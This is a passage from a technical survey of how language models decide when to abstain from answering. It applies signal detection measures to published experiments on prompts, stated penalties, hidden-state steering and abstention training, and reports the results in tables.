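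### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory can separate the two faults. According to *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), psychologists developed it over seven decades of research on perception to measure separately how well an observer distinguishes two states and how readily the observer reports one of them.

Suppose each question gives the model some level of confidence. Known questions get higher levels on average, so a plot of how often each level occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for known questions further to the right. The model answers whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. K is the share of the known curve to the right of the threshold, and 1 − U is the share of the unknown curve to the right of it.

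If both curves are normal and equally wide, K and U determine everything else. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(K) − z(1 − U)

c = −[z(K) + z(1 − U)]/2.

The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′, which is 0 when the curves coincide. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c. The model tends to answer when c is negative and to abstain when c is positive.

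For the smaller Llama 2 with the prior prompt on TriviaQA, K is 96.3% and 1 − U is 92.5%. The corresponding z values are 1.79 and 1.44, so d′ is 0.35 and c is −1.61. The table gives the same calculation for the other prompts. Chen and colleagues published only K, U and S. The last column shows the S that each prompt would reach if its threshold were at the midpoint, where S is highest for a given d′.

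| Prompt, TriviaQA | d′ | c | S | S at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prior | 0.35 | −1.61 | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| 7B, posterior | 0.74 | −0.17 | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| 7B, in-context IDK | 0.45 | −0.87 | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| 7B, verbalized confidence | 0.66 | +1.40 | 55.1% | 62.9% |
| 13B, verbalized confidence | 0.75 | +0.12 | 64.4% | 64.5% |

With the smaller model, verbalized confidence scored nine points below the posterior prompt, but the two prompts had almost the same d′ (sampling error is 0.1 to 0.2 either way). On these assumptions, the confidence prompt's main fault was its threshold, and a better threshold also accounts for most of its improvement with model size. S rose by 9.3 points from the smaller to the larger model, and moving the smaller model's threshold to +0.12 would have raised S by 7.8 points with no change in d′.

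Verbalized confidence may have a high c partly because the model now answers some known questions wrongly, which lowers K just as abstaining does.

### A lopsided threshold can be the right one

Whether a threshold is misplaced depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, L, and on the share of questions the model knows, a. Maximizing the expected score from earlier, aK − L(1 − a)(1 − U), gives the best threshold as

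c* = ln[L(1 − a)/a]/d′.

Solving for L gives the penalty that each prompt's threshold suits. For the smaller Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the penalty is about 0.5 for the prior prompt, 0.6 for in-context IDK, 0.7 for the posterior prompt and 2.1 for verbalized confidence. None of these penalties is unreasonable, but nobody chose them.

The share of known questions matters a lot for newer models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* tested several models on TriviaQA with a Yes-or-No prior prompt. The paper reports d′, and K, U and c can be calculated from its other numbers.

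| Model | Questions known | Yes replies | K | U | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 93% | 95% | 23% | 0.94 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 97% | 12% | 0.68 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 84% | 47% | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 50% | 36% | 48% | 76% | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 54% | 15% | 17% | 88% | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 47% | 19% | 20% | 81% | 0.04 | 0.9 |

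GPT-5.2 knew the answers to 85% of the questions, so it had to reply Yes to most of them to score well. Its 93% Yes replies and U of 23% are therefore weaker evidence of collapse than they seem. Its threshold suits a penalty of about 1.9, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's suits one of about 8. GPT-5.2's threshold would be far too lenient on questions it mostly gets wrong.

Gemma 3, by contrast, barely distinguished the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. It replied No to about four in five of each. Its d′ was 0.04, so even the best threshold would give an S of only 51%.

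### What if the curves differ in width?

The calculations above assume equally wide curves, but there is evidence against that. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence signal. If the curves are equally wide, plotting z(K) against z(1 − U) at many thresholds gives a line with slope 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.65 for the two chat models on TriviaQA, so confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones.

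With a slope of s, the usual replacement for d′ is

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(K) − s × z(1 − U)].

Applying it to the Llama 2 results shows how much depends on the assumption.

| Prompt, TriviaQA | Slope 1 | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prior | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| 7B, posterior | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 7B, in-context IDK | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 7B, verbalized confidence | 0.66 | 0.35 | −0.04 |
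| 13B, verbalized confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

If the slope were 0.6, the prior prompt would go from worst to best, the smaller model's confidence numbers would be useless, and the larger model's improvement would be a real gain in discrimination. Only the two prompts with thresholds near the midpoint would keep roughly the same value. Nobody has measured the slope for these replies, and it may differ from the slope for token probabilities, so identifying which fault an extreme prompt has requires K and U at several thresholds rather than a single pair.

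Fitted values can mislead even then. Cacioli concludes from dₐ that Mistral separates right from wrong answers better than Llama 3 (1.97 against 1.39), but he also reports a higher AUROC for Llama 3 (0.77 against 0.71), and AUROC doesn't assume a particular curve shape.

When K is 100%, z(K) is infinite, so we can't estimate d′ or c. A common correction adds half a reply to each count. For the larger Llama 2 with the posterior prompt, this gives a d′ of 0.62 on TriviaQA and −0.36 on Natural Questions. But the model replied "Unsure" only three times on TriviaQA and never on Natural Questions, so we can't tell from these values whether a signal was there.

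### Five suspected causes

One possible cause is a bias toward particular reply words. In Lv and colleagues' label test, replacing "true" and "false" with "1" and "2" moved the threshold c from −0.25 to 0.32 and left d′ almost unchanged (0.91 and 0.98). Only the labels differed, so this is causal evidence that words can move the threshold. But when the prompt had no worked examples, the model judged practically every question answerable, whichever labels were used, so a bias toward the word "true" can't fully explain that result.

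Another cause is a prompt that already suggests the reply. "Are you sure that the answer is Numbersixvalor?" presents the name as a candidate worth considering, and models are more confident in the same answer when it appears in their own turn of the conversation. A prompt can also push a model toward abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but Llama 3.1 70B on only 4%. The team didn't test a neutral prompt, so the effect of the warning is unknown, but it clearly didn't make every model abstain often.

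Irrelevant text can have a similar effect. When Ren and colleagues added random Wikipedia passages to the prompt, GPT-4's c rose from about −1.3 to 0.5, while d′ fell only from 0.9 to 0.8.

Wording also mattered. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* compared the smaller Llama 2's replies to randomly chosen prior and posterior wordings. The replies agreed on 35.2% of TriviaQA questions, 22.2% of Natural Questions and 39.3% of PopQA. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so agreement as low as 22% suggests that some wordings drew mostly positive replies and others mostly negative ones, as they would if each had its own threshold. These figures don't show which kind of prompt, or which words, made the difference.

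Habits from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, may be a third cause. The best evidence comes from the Abstain-R1 experiments, where adding a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, with nothing else changed, moved c from 0.29 to −0.18 and left d′ almost the same (1.28 and 1.30).

Released models show changes of the same kind, though the cause is harder to isolate because a new version differs from the old one in many ways. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools and should sometimes decline to act. It defines c with the opposite sign, so the signs are reversed here to match the convention above. From one generation of DeepSeek's model to the next, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while c fell from −0.49 to −0.76, meaning the newer model acted more readily. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, c fell from −0.13 to −0.47,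 but d′ also rose, from 1.37 to 1.78.

Changing the questions is enough to move the threshold under a fixed prompt. The table gives d′ and c for the smaller Llama 2.

| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.35, −1.61 | 0.62, −1.57 | −0.08, −0.43 |
| Posterior | 0.74, −0.17 | 0.46, −0.09 | 0.47, 0.71 |
| In-context IDK | 0.45, −0.87 | 0.48, 0.15 | 0.86, 0.62 |
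| Verbalized confidence | 0.66, 1.40 | 0.71, 1.29 | 1.00, 1.43 |

With the same four examples in the prompt, c ranged from −0.87 on TriviaQA to 0.62 on PopQA. This could happen even if the model's confidence threshold for answering stayed the same. PopQA asks about many obscure people and works. If these lower the model's confidence on both known and unknown questions, both confidence curves shift left, and c rises because it measures the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them.

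The last possible cause is coarse confidence numbers. Chen and colleagues searched for the threshold with the best S, so a c of 1.40 is surprising. The smaller model may have used so few different numbers that every threshold let through either nearly all its answers or very few, as in the earlier example with replies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often the model gave each number.

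### Moving the threshold from inside

These experiments change the input or the training. Researchers can also change the hidden states while the model runs, which directly tests whether something in them controls abstention.

Kumaran and colleagues first tested whether GPT-4o's confidence was linked to when it abstained. They measured its confidence on each question without the option to abstain, adjusting its token probabilities to match its accuracy, and then checked when it abstained once it had the option. It abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%, and it shifted gradually from answering to abstaining as its confidence fell. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

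But GPT-4o used this information poorly. When it was given the option to abstain, its right answers fell from 637 to 300 and its wrong ones from 363 to 134. If its underlying answers stayed the same, as they mostly did, it kept 47% of its right answers (K) and withheld 63% of its wrong ones (U), which average to an S of 55%. The adjusted token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, which would allow an S of roughly 82%.

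To test causation, the team used Gemma 3 27B, whose hidden states they could edit. They took 50 questions that the model answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it only slightly did. They then subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. On 500 other questions, adding the resulting vector to the hidden states cut abstention to 7.0%, while subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered differed much less, at 53.7% with the vector added and 59.2% with it subtracted.

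The paper attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less certain than the effect itself, because the paper's measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option. Under greedy decoding, the model abstains exactly when that option is the most probable, so a greater willingness to abstain would also be measured as a shift in confidence.

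Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that make it answer or abstain. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the model wrote its first token, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. The sign of this margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

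The team then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and to each of the layers between them. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first under pressure to open every gate and then under pressure to close every gate. They classed a part as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. About 5% of the parts in a typical model fell into one of these two groups.

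Amplifying either group by a factor of up to three changed the decisions. The values of d′ and c below are approximate because they come from the error rates averaged over the ten models.

| Intervention | Abstains on answerable | Answers unanswerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Amplify answering parts | 21.0% | 41.8% | 1.01 | −0.30 |
| Amplify abstaining parts | 41.5% | 19.7% | 1.07 | 0.32 |

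Both interventions moved the threshold for answering but barely changed discrimination, which is how well a model separates questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. This is some of the clearest causal evidence that a model's readiness to answer can change without a similar change in discrimination.

Removing parts gave a less clear result, because the models answered more often when either the abstaining or the answering parts were removed. Removing the abstaining parts lowered the AUROC of the margin by only 0.03, which again looks like a moved threshold. Removing the answering parts lowered it by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random parts. So the answering parts both push the models towards an answer and carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question.

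The paper attributes collapse to a push to answer that builds up in earlier layers and a correction that comes too late and too weakly. The order of the layers is an observation, but amplification supports the claim that the correction is too weak. Even when the team amplified the abstaining parts a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions, whereas amplifying the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions. The study covers only questions with no reliable answer, not ordinary questions that a model gets wrong, such as the one about the Grand National.

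A mechanism for recognizing names may matter more for those cases. Nguyen et al. cite earlier studies that traced some invented answers to misfires in circuits that recognize entities. Ferrando et al. and Lindsey et al. both published work on such features in 2025. Such a misfire could explain "Numbersixvalor" if the model recognized the famous race and therefore answered as if it knew the winner, but no one has tested this on the Llama 2 models.

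### A prompt as a blunt control

If prompts mainly move the threshold, an instruction to abstain should reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) call such prompting "a coarse global control" and report an extreme case with LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. An instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the image didn't support an answer raised correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

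That description fits some tasks better than others. With Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model that also accepts images, a similar instruction raised correct abstentions on text-only maths problems from 71.0% to 82.4% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones only from 71.3% to 67.5%. On questions that require combining several documents, it raised correct abstentions by 7.6 points but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points.

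The team's alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found some features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and others when it correctly answered. Their method strengthens the first group and weakens the second, mostly on questions where the abstention features are already active.

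Adding a fixed amount to the score of the abstention option, which changes only the threshold, gave 31.2% accuracy on answerable image questions and 43.3% correct abstentions on unanswerable ones. Changing the features gave 31.5% and 50.3%, so it did somewhat more than move the threshold. The gain is modest, and accuracy on answerable questions still fell by six points.

### Finding the fault in a particular prompt

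An operator whose prompt gives nearly the same decision every time can work through five steps.

1. **Count the decisions.** Put the prompt to a few hundred graded questions and calculate K, U, d′ and c. With 200 known and 200 unknown questions and a threshold near the midpoint, the margin of error for d′ is about 0.25. At a threshold as extreme as that of the smaller Llama 2's prior prompt it is about 0.4, so that prompt's d′ of 0.35 would be indistinguishable from zero.

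2. **Swap the reply labels.** Exchange the meanings of the two words, and in a separate test their order. A model that is judging the question will change its word when the meanings change. If it keeps giving the same word, the word is driving the decision.

3. **Paraphrase the prompt.** A prompt that told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated confidence hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on under 5% of questions at most settings. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases. With the required confidence set to 100%, 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%. The team kept the paraphrase with the highest rate, which shows only that a prompt can make the model abstain. To find one that makes it abstain on the right questions, compare S.

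4. **Read the probabilities of the reply tokens.** Their AUROC limits what a new threshold can achieve. With equally wide curves, the best possible S is Φ(z(AUROC)/√2), where Φ turns a z value back into a proportion. An AUROC of 0.6 allows an S of about 57%, 0.7 allows 64%, 0.8 allows 72% and 0.9 allows 82%. Where the provider hides the probabilities, the share of Yes replies over repeated samples is a rough substitute, but it is useless if every sample is the same.

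5. **Refit the threshold.** Choose a new one on half of the graded questions, using S or the penalty that applies, and test it on the other half.

If AUROC is high and refitting the threshold clearly raises S, the original threshold was misplaced. The P(True) values of the maths-trained Qwen3-8B are nearly all high but well ranked, so they meet the first condition, a high AUROC.

If AUROC stays near 0.5 whatever the wording and labels, the reply has no usable signal. A weak signal is more common than none. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 replied No to 82% of questions and had an S of 54%. The AUROC of its Yes probability was 0.601, so the best threshold would raise S only to about 57%.

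The model may still have information that its reply leaves out. On PopQA, the smaller Llama 2's Yes-or-No replies had a d′ of −0.08, slightly worse than chance, while the lowest token probability in its answers had an AUROC of 0.85. In such cases, the operator should use that probability instead of the reply, or train the model to report it. Training Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA raised the d′ of its Yes-or-No replies from 0.04 to 0.92, which changing the threshold could not have done.

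## Do stated penalties and thresholds move the balance?

A prompt can specify a penalty for wrong answers or a minimum confidence for answering. If models followed such instructions well, an operator could set the threshold in plain words, without token probabilities or a separate program. To follow them, a model needs some internal estimate of whether it is right and must compare that estimate with the stated number.

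### The rule a stated penalty implies

As shown earlier, an answer is worth giving when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make a chosen confidence t the threshold, we can reverse the formula and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). If a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

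p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Score if p = 0.6 | Score if p = 0.8 | Score if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.9, a model that follows the rule gives only the last of these three answers. By the same rule, an answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth giving until the penalty reaches 19, so a model that keeps answering easy questions under a penalty of 5 may be behaving correctly.

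### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most widely used benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With no penalty for errors, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such grading encourages models to guess, because developers compete on these benchmarks. For example, a model that guesses on 100 questions, with a 10% chance of being right each time, scores about 10 points more than if it had abstained, but makes about 90 false statements.

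They propose changing how the main benchmarks score answers, instead of only adding separate tests for hallucination. Each question's instructions would state the confidence target t and the matching penalty, t/(1 − t). A grader could then test the same model at several values of t.

Any choice of t can be criticized as arbitrary, and it may change which model ranks first. The same is true of right-or-wrong grading, which implicitly sets t to zero. Reporting results at several thresholds would show where the ranking changes.

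The objection that a stated target tests two abilities at once is harder to answer. The model needs useful internal confidence, and it must adjust its responses to the target. A model with good internal confidence that doesn't adjust to the target may score no better than one with no useful confidence. Someone who wants to control a model through its prompt needs both abilities, but a developer trying to fix the model would need to measure them separately, for instance by also reporting AUROC.

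The argument about incentives also doesn't show that models will respond to the new instructions. That depends on how current models behave when a prompt states a threshold or penalty, and on whether training can improve their response.

### One experiment with warnings and thresholds

Kumaran and colleagues tested a general warning and numerical thresholds in a four-phase experiment. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B.

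In the first phase, the models could not abstain, and the team measured their confidence from the option probabilities, rescaled using separate questions. In another call, the team showed each model its answer and had it choose one of ten confidence phrases. The probabilities had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, and the phrases only 0.53 to 0.60. The paper's main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's probabilities, apparently on the separate questions, but its supplement gives 0.746 on the 1,000 test questions. With the lower figure, a threshold could reach an S of at most about 68%, not the 82% calculated earlier.

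The second phase added the option to abstain and the "safe than sorry" warning described earlier. The table compares its results with those of the first phase, assuming the models' underlying answers stayed the same.

| Model | Abstains | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | K / U / S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 135 | 137 | 76 / 31 / 53 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 43.8% | 257 | 181 | 61 / 53 / 57 |
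| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 337 | 229 | 47 / 63 / 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 539 | 281 | 20 / 87 / 54 |

Every model was only slightly better than chance at choosing when to abstain, perhaps partly because abstention depended on more than the option probabilities. In all four models, the confidence phrases helped predict abstention even after the team accounted for those probabilities, although the phrases predicted which answers were right less well than the probabilities did.

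The third phase was the intervention on Gemma's hidden states described earlier. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without it. The intervention could lower that rate to 7.0% or raise it to 66.5%.

In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a number. It told the model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if that estimate exceeded a threshold T. Otherwise the model was to choose the option to consult an oracle. The team varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and fitted a curve of the form

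probability of abstaining = 1/(1 + exp(−(T − T₅₀)/τ)).

T₅₀ is the stated threshold at which the model abstains half the time, and τ measures how gradually it switches from answering to abstaining. If a model followed the instruction perfectly, T₅₀ would equal its confidence and τ would be close to zero. The next table uses the fitted values to estimate how often each model abstains when its confidence is 80%. The ideal model would never abstain at a threshold of 50 and always abstain at 90.

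| Model | T₅₀ | Abstains when T = 50 | Abstains when T = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 53% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 33% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 70 | 34% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 24% | 46% |

These estimates are for a question of average difficulty, except that GPT-4o's omit a difficulty term that would change them by only a few points. The paper omits this term from its worked examples for all four models. It therefore gets a T₅₀ of 76 for DeepSeek, close to the ideal of 80, and describes DeepSeek's calibration as near-perfect. When the term is included, DeepSeek answers too readily on a question of average difficulty.

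All four models responded to the size of the threshold, but none followed it closely. According to its fitted curve, GPT-4o would abstain about 70% of the time at a confidence of 40%, even when told to answer with any confidence above zero.

Raising the threshold by 10 points increased GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered by only about 1.1 points. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it answered everything, so at a threshold of 90 its accuracy probably stayed well below the 90% that a calibrated model following the instruction would reach.

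### Consequences without a number

Other prompts include warnings of consequences without specifying how large they are. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) compares two prompt clauses from *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, a 2024 study of text-only questions by an overlapping team. The standard clause allows the model to abstain, while the extreme clause increasingly pressures it to do so and spells out consequences for wrong answers.

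One of their tests used science, engineering and medical questions with images. The team made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or adding a contradiction. Each cell gives the figure for the standard clause first, then the figure for the extreme one.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7%, 59.7% | 1.2%, 41.7% |
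| GPT-5 | 68.3%, 61.8% | 4.9%, 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 50.0%, 47.3% | 4.0%, 18.2% |

With the extreme clause, Claude would lose 1 right answer and avoid about 40 unsupported ones per 100 questions of each kind. GPT-5 would lose 6 or 7 and avoid 32, and Qwen would lose about 3 and avoid 14. Each percentage for answerable questions has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the losses for Claude and Qwen could be due to chance.

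This trade-off is much better than the one Kumaran and colleagues found with their warning. This is probably because their questions were all answerable, while the altered questions contain a visible gap or contradiction that a model may detect when prompted to be careful.

Making the model assess its answer may be enough to produce the extreme clause's effect, even without the threat. Under the standard clause, asking GPT-5 to add a confidence score from 1 to 5 raised its abstentions on unanswerable questions from 4.9% to 39.0%, slightly more than the extreme clause did. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 62.8%, about the same as with the extreme clause.

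Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that good abstention requires training rather than better prompts. Prompts can help considerably with these questions, as the results with the extreme clause show, but 43% of the unanswerable questions still got an answer under the best single-model prompt. With the standard clause, adding a second model call to check each answer raised Claude's abstention rate on unanswerable questions to 82.9% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones to 38.2%.

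### Stated penalties from 1 to 100

The extreme clause has only one strength, so it can't show whether models respond to the size of a penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, with penalties of different sizes. Their prompt awarded 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", deducted 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and told the model to maximize its expected reward. To do that, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, 83%, 96% or 99%, respectively. A control prompt allowed abstention without mentioning a penalty.

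On GSM8K, the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. This isn't clearly a mistake at the two lower penalties. The models got 85% to 96% of the problems right under the control prompt, and even a model with 85% accuracy scores 0.10 per question by always answering at a penalty of 5. The failure to abstain is clearest at the two highest penalties, where even a model with 96% accuracy scores −0.04 per question (at a penalty of 25) or −3.04 (at 100) by always answering.

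On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the 11 models abstained under any of the five prompts, in about 70,000 replies, though they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. The paper reports that every model scored below zero at penalties of 5 or more, which doesn't fit these error rates. A model that answers every question and gets 6% wrong scores 0.64 at a penalty of 5.

On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 22 under the control prompt to 93 at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 7 to 49. But GPT-4o still answered 355 questions at that penalty, and more than 3 wrong answers would have made its score negative. Since this compares no stated penalty with the largest one, some of the increase may come from mentioning a penalty at all rather than from its size.

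In one example from the paper, a model considers the penalty but doesn't act on it. With 5 points at stake on a question about two people's salaries, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was safest because the question didn't say how much one salary had risen. It then answered 99,076.92, which the grader marked wrong. That figure is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, so the question or its reference answer may be flawed. In a second example, with a penalty of 25, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on a question that required only adding 7, 21 and 12 kittens.

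*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* by Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), which Mohamadi and colleagues also cite, tested whether models adapt their decisions to different levels of risk. It found that models answer too often when errors are costly. Even the strongest models needed a chain of separate prompts to adapt well.

Models therefore react to more than the mention of a number, at least when the prompt states a confidence threshold directly. A penalty adds a step, because the model has to convert it into a threshold before comparing that with its confidence. This may be why penalties had less effect, although the two experiments also used different questions and models.

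### Putting the penalty into training

Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty in training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five penalties on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns show each copy's difference, in percentage points, from the one trained without a penalty.

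| Training penalty | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 25.6 | 8.7 |

Training with a penalty of 1 avoided about six wrong answers for each right answer lost, a better ratio than any prompt achieved in the Llama 2 comparison. Higher penalties mostly removed right answers. On these figures, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 also scores best when scoring deducts 2 or 5 points for a wrong answer. With a 5-point deduction, for example, it scores 0.564 per question, compared with 0.557 for the copy trained with a penalty of 5. In a separate run with greedy decoding, the copy trained with a penalty of 2 had a small lead at that deduction. So even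 in training, the exact size of a moderate penalty made little difference.

Very high penalties can make a model abstain on everything. When trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to about 10%, but it still abstained on most hard ones.

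Training a separate copy for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so the team also tried to train a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in its prompt. For each training problem, they stated a penalty chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The trained model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies.

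This may be because a model can do fairly well by learning one level of caution. If it ignores the stated number, its average reward is the same as under a fixed penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five values. Learning to use the number would bring a further gain. A model that the team trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one given varying penalties. The team also reports that a similar method by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), which stated a threshold t during training, produced a model that did not adapt to t.

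Another comparison used a model trained to state its confidence and a program that applied the threshold L/(1 + L) to that confidence, where L is the penalty. At a penalty of 1, this gave almost the same results as Reinforced Hesitation. At a penalty of 10, it answered only 42.7% of problems correctly, compared with 62.9% for Reinforced Hesitation, while their error rates were nearly equal.

Some of that gap comes from using the theoretical threshold without checking it. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 cut the share of right answers from 80.9% to 42.7%, which means many of the confidence values must have fallen between the two. At a penalty of 10, keeping the threshold at 0.83 would have reduced Reinforced Hesitation's advantage from about 19 points per 100 questions to about 12.

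### Keeping control outside the model

A model trained to abstain usually has one fixed answer rate, which makes it hard to compare with a system whose threshold can move. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare the two at the same coverage, c, the share of questions answered. They divide the error rate among those answers, r, into parts:

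r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans is the number of answers that training changed from wrong to right, minus the number it changed from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong.

For example, the mixed policy from the first section answers 56 of 100 questions. The original model is wrong on 60, and 36 of the 44 abstentions (0.82) withhold a wrong answer. G_ans is zero because the answers don't change. The formula gives 0.60/0.56 − (0.44/0.56) × 0.82, or 0.43, which matches the 24 wrong answers among the 56 given.

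The team applied this to TruthRL, a training method that scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the original model's token probabilities, but 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%. On this evidence, the training improved what the model knew or could recall more than its choice of when to abstain.

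This led Zhang and colleagues to separate the two tasks. Their method, TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), first trains the model by reinforcement learning to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining. A separate confidence estimator then scores each answer, and the operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

When TAPS used a probe on the model's hidden states as its estimator, its average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, a modest lead. It beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, by 9.4. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less useful, so the probe had to be retrained on graded answers from the trained model. This form of TAPS needs access to hidden states, so users of closed models can't use it.

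Zhang and colleagues also retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and its answer rate barely changed. Abstention rates ranged widely in the MATH experiment, but its penalties are on a different scale from TruthRL's abstention rewards. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention earns r_abs, the threshold is (1 + r_abs)/2, and the equivalent penalty is (1 + r_abs)/(1 − r_abs). An abstention reward of 0.3 corresponds to a penalty of only 1.86. On MATH, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 increased abstention by just 2 points, and most of the change came between 5 and 10.

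## Do the models of 2025 and 2026 abstain better when asked?

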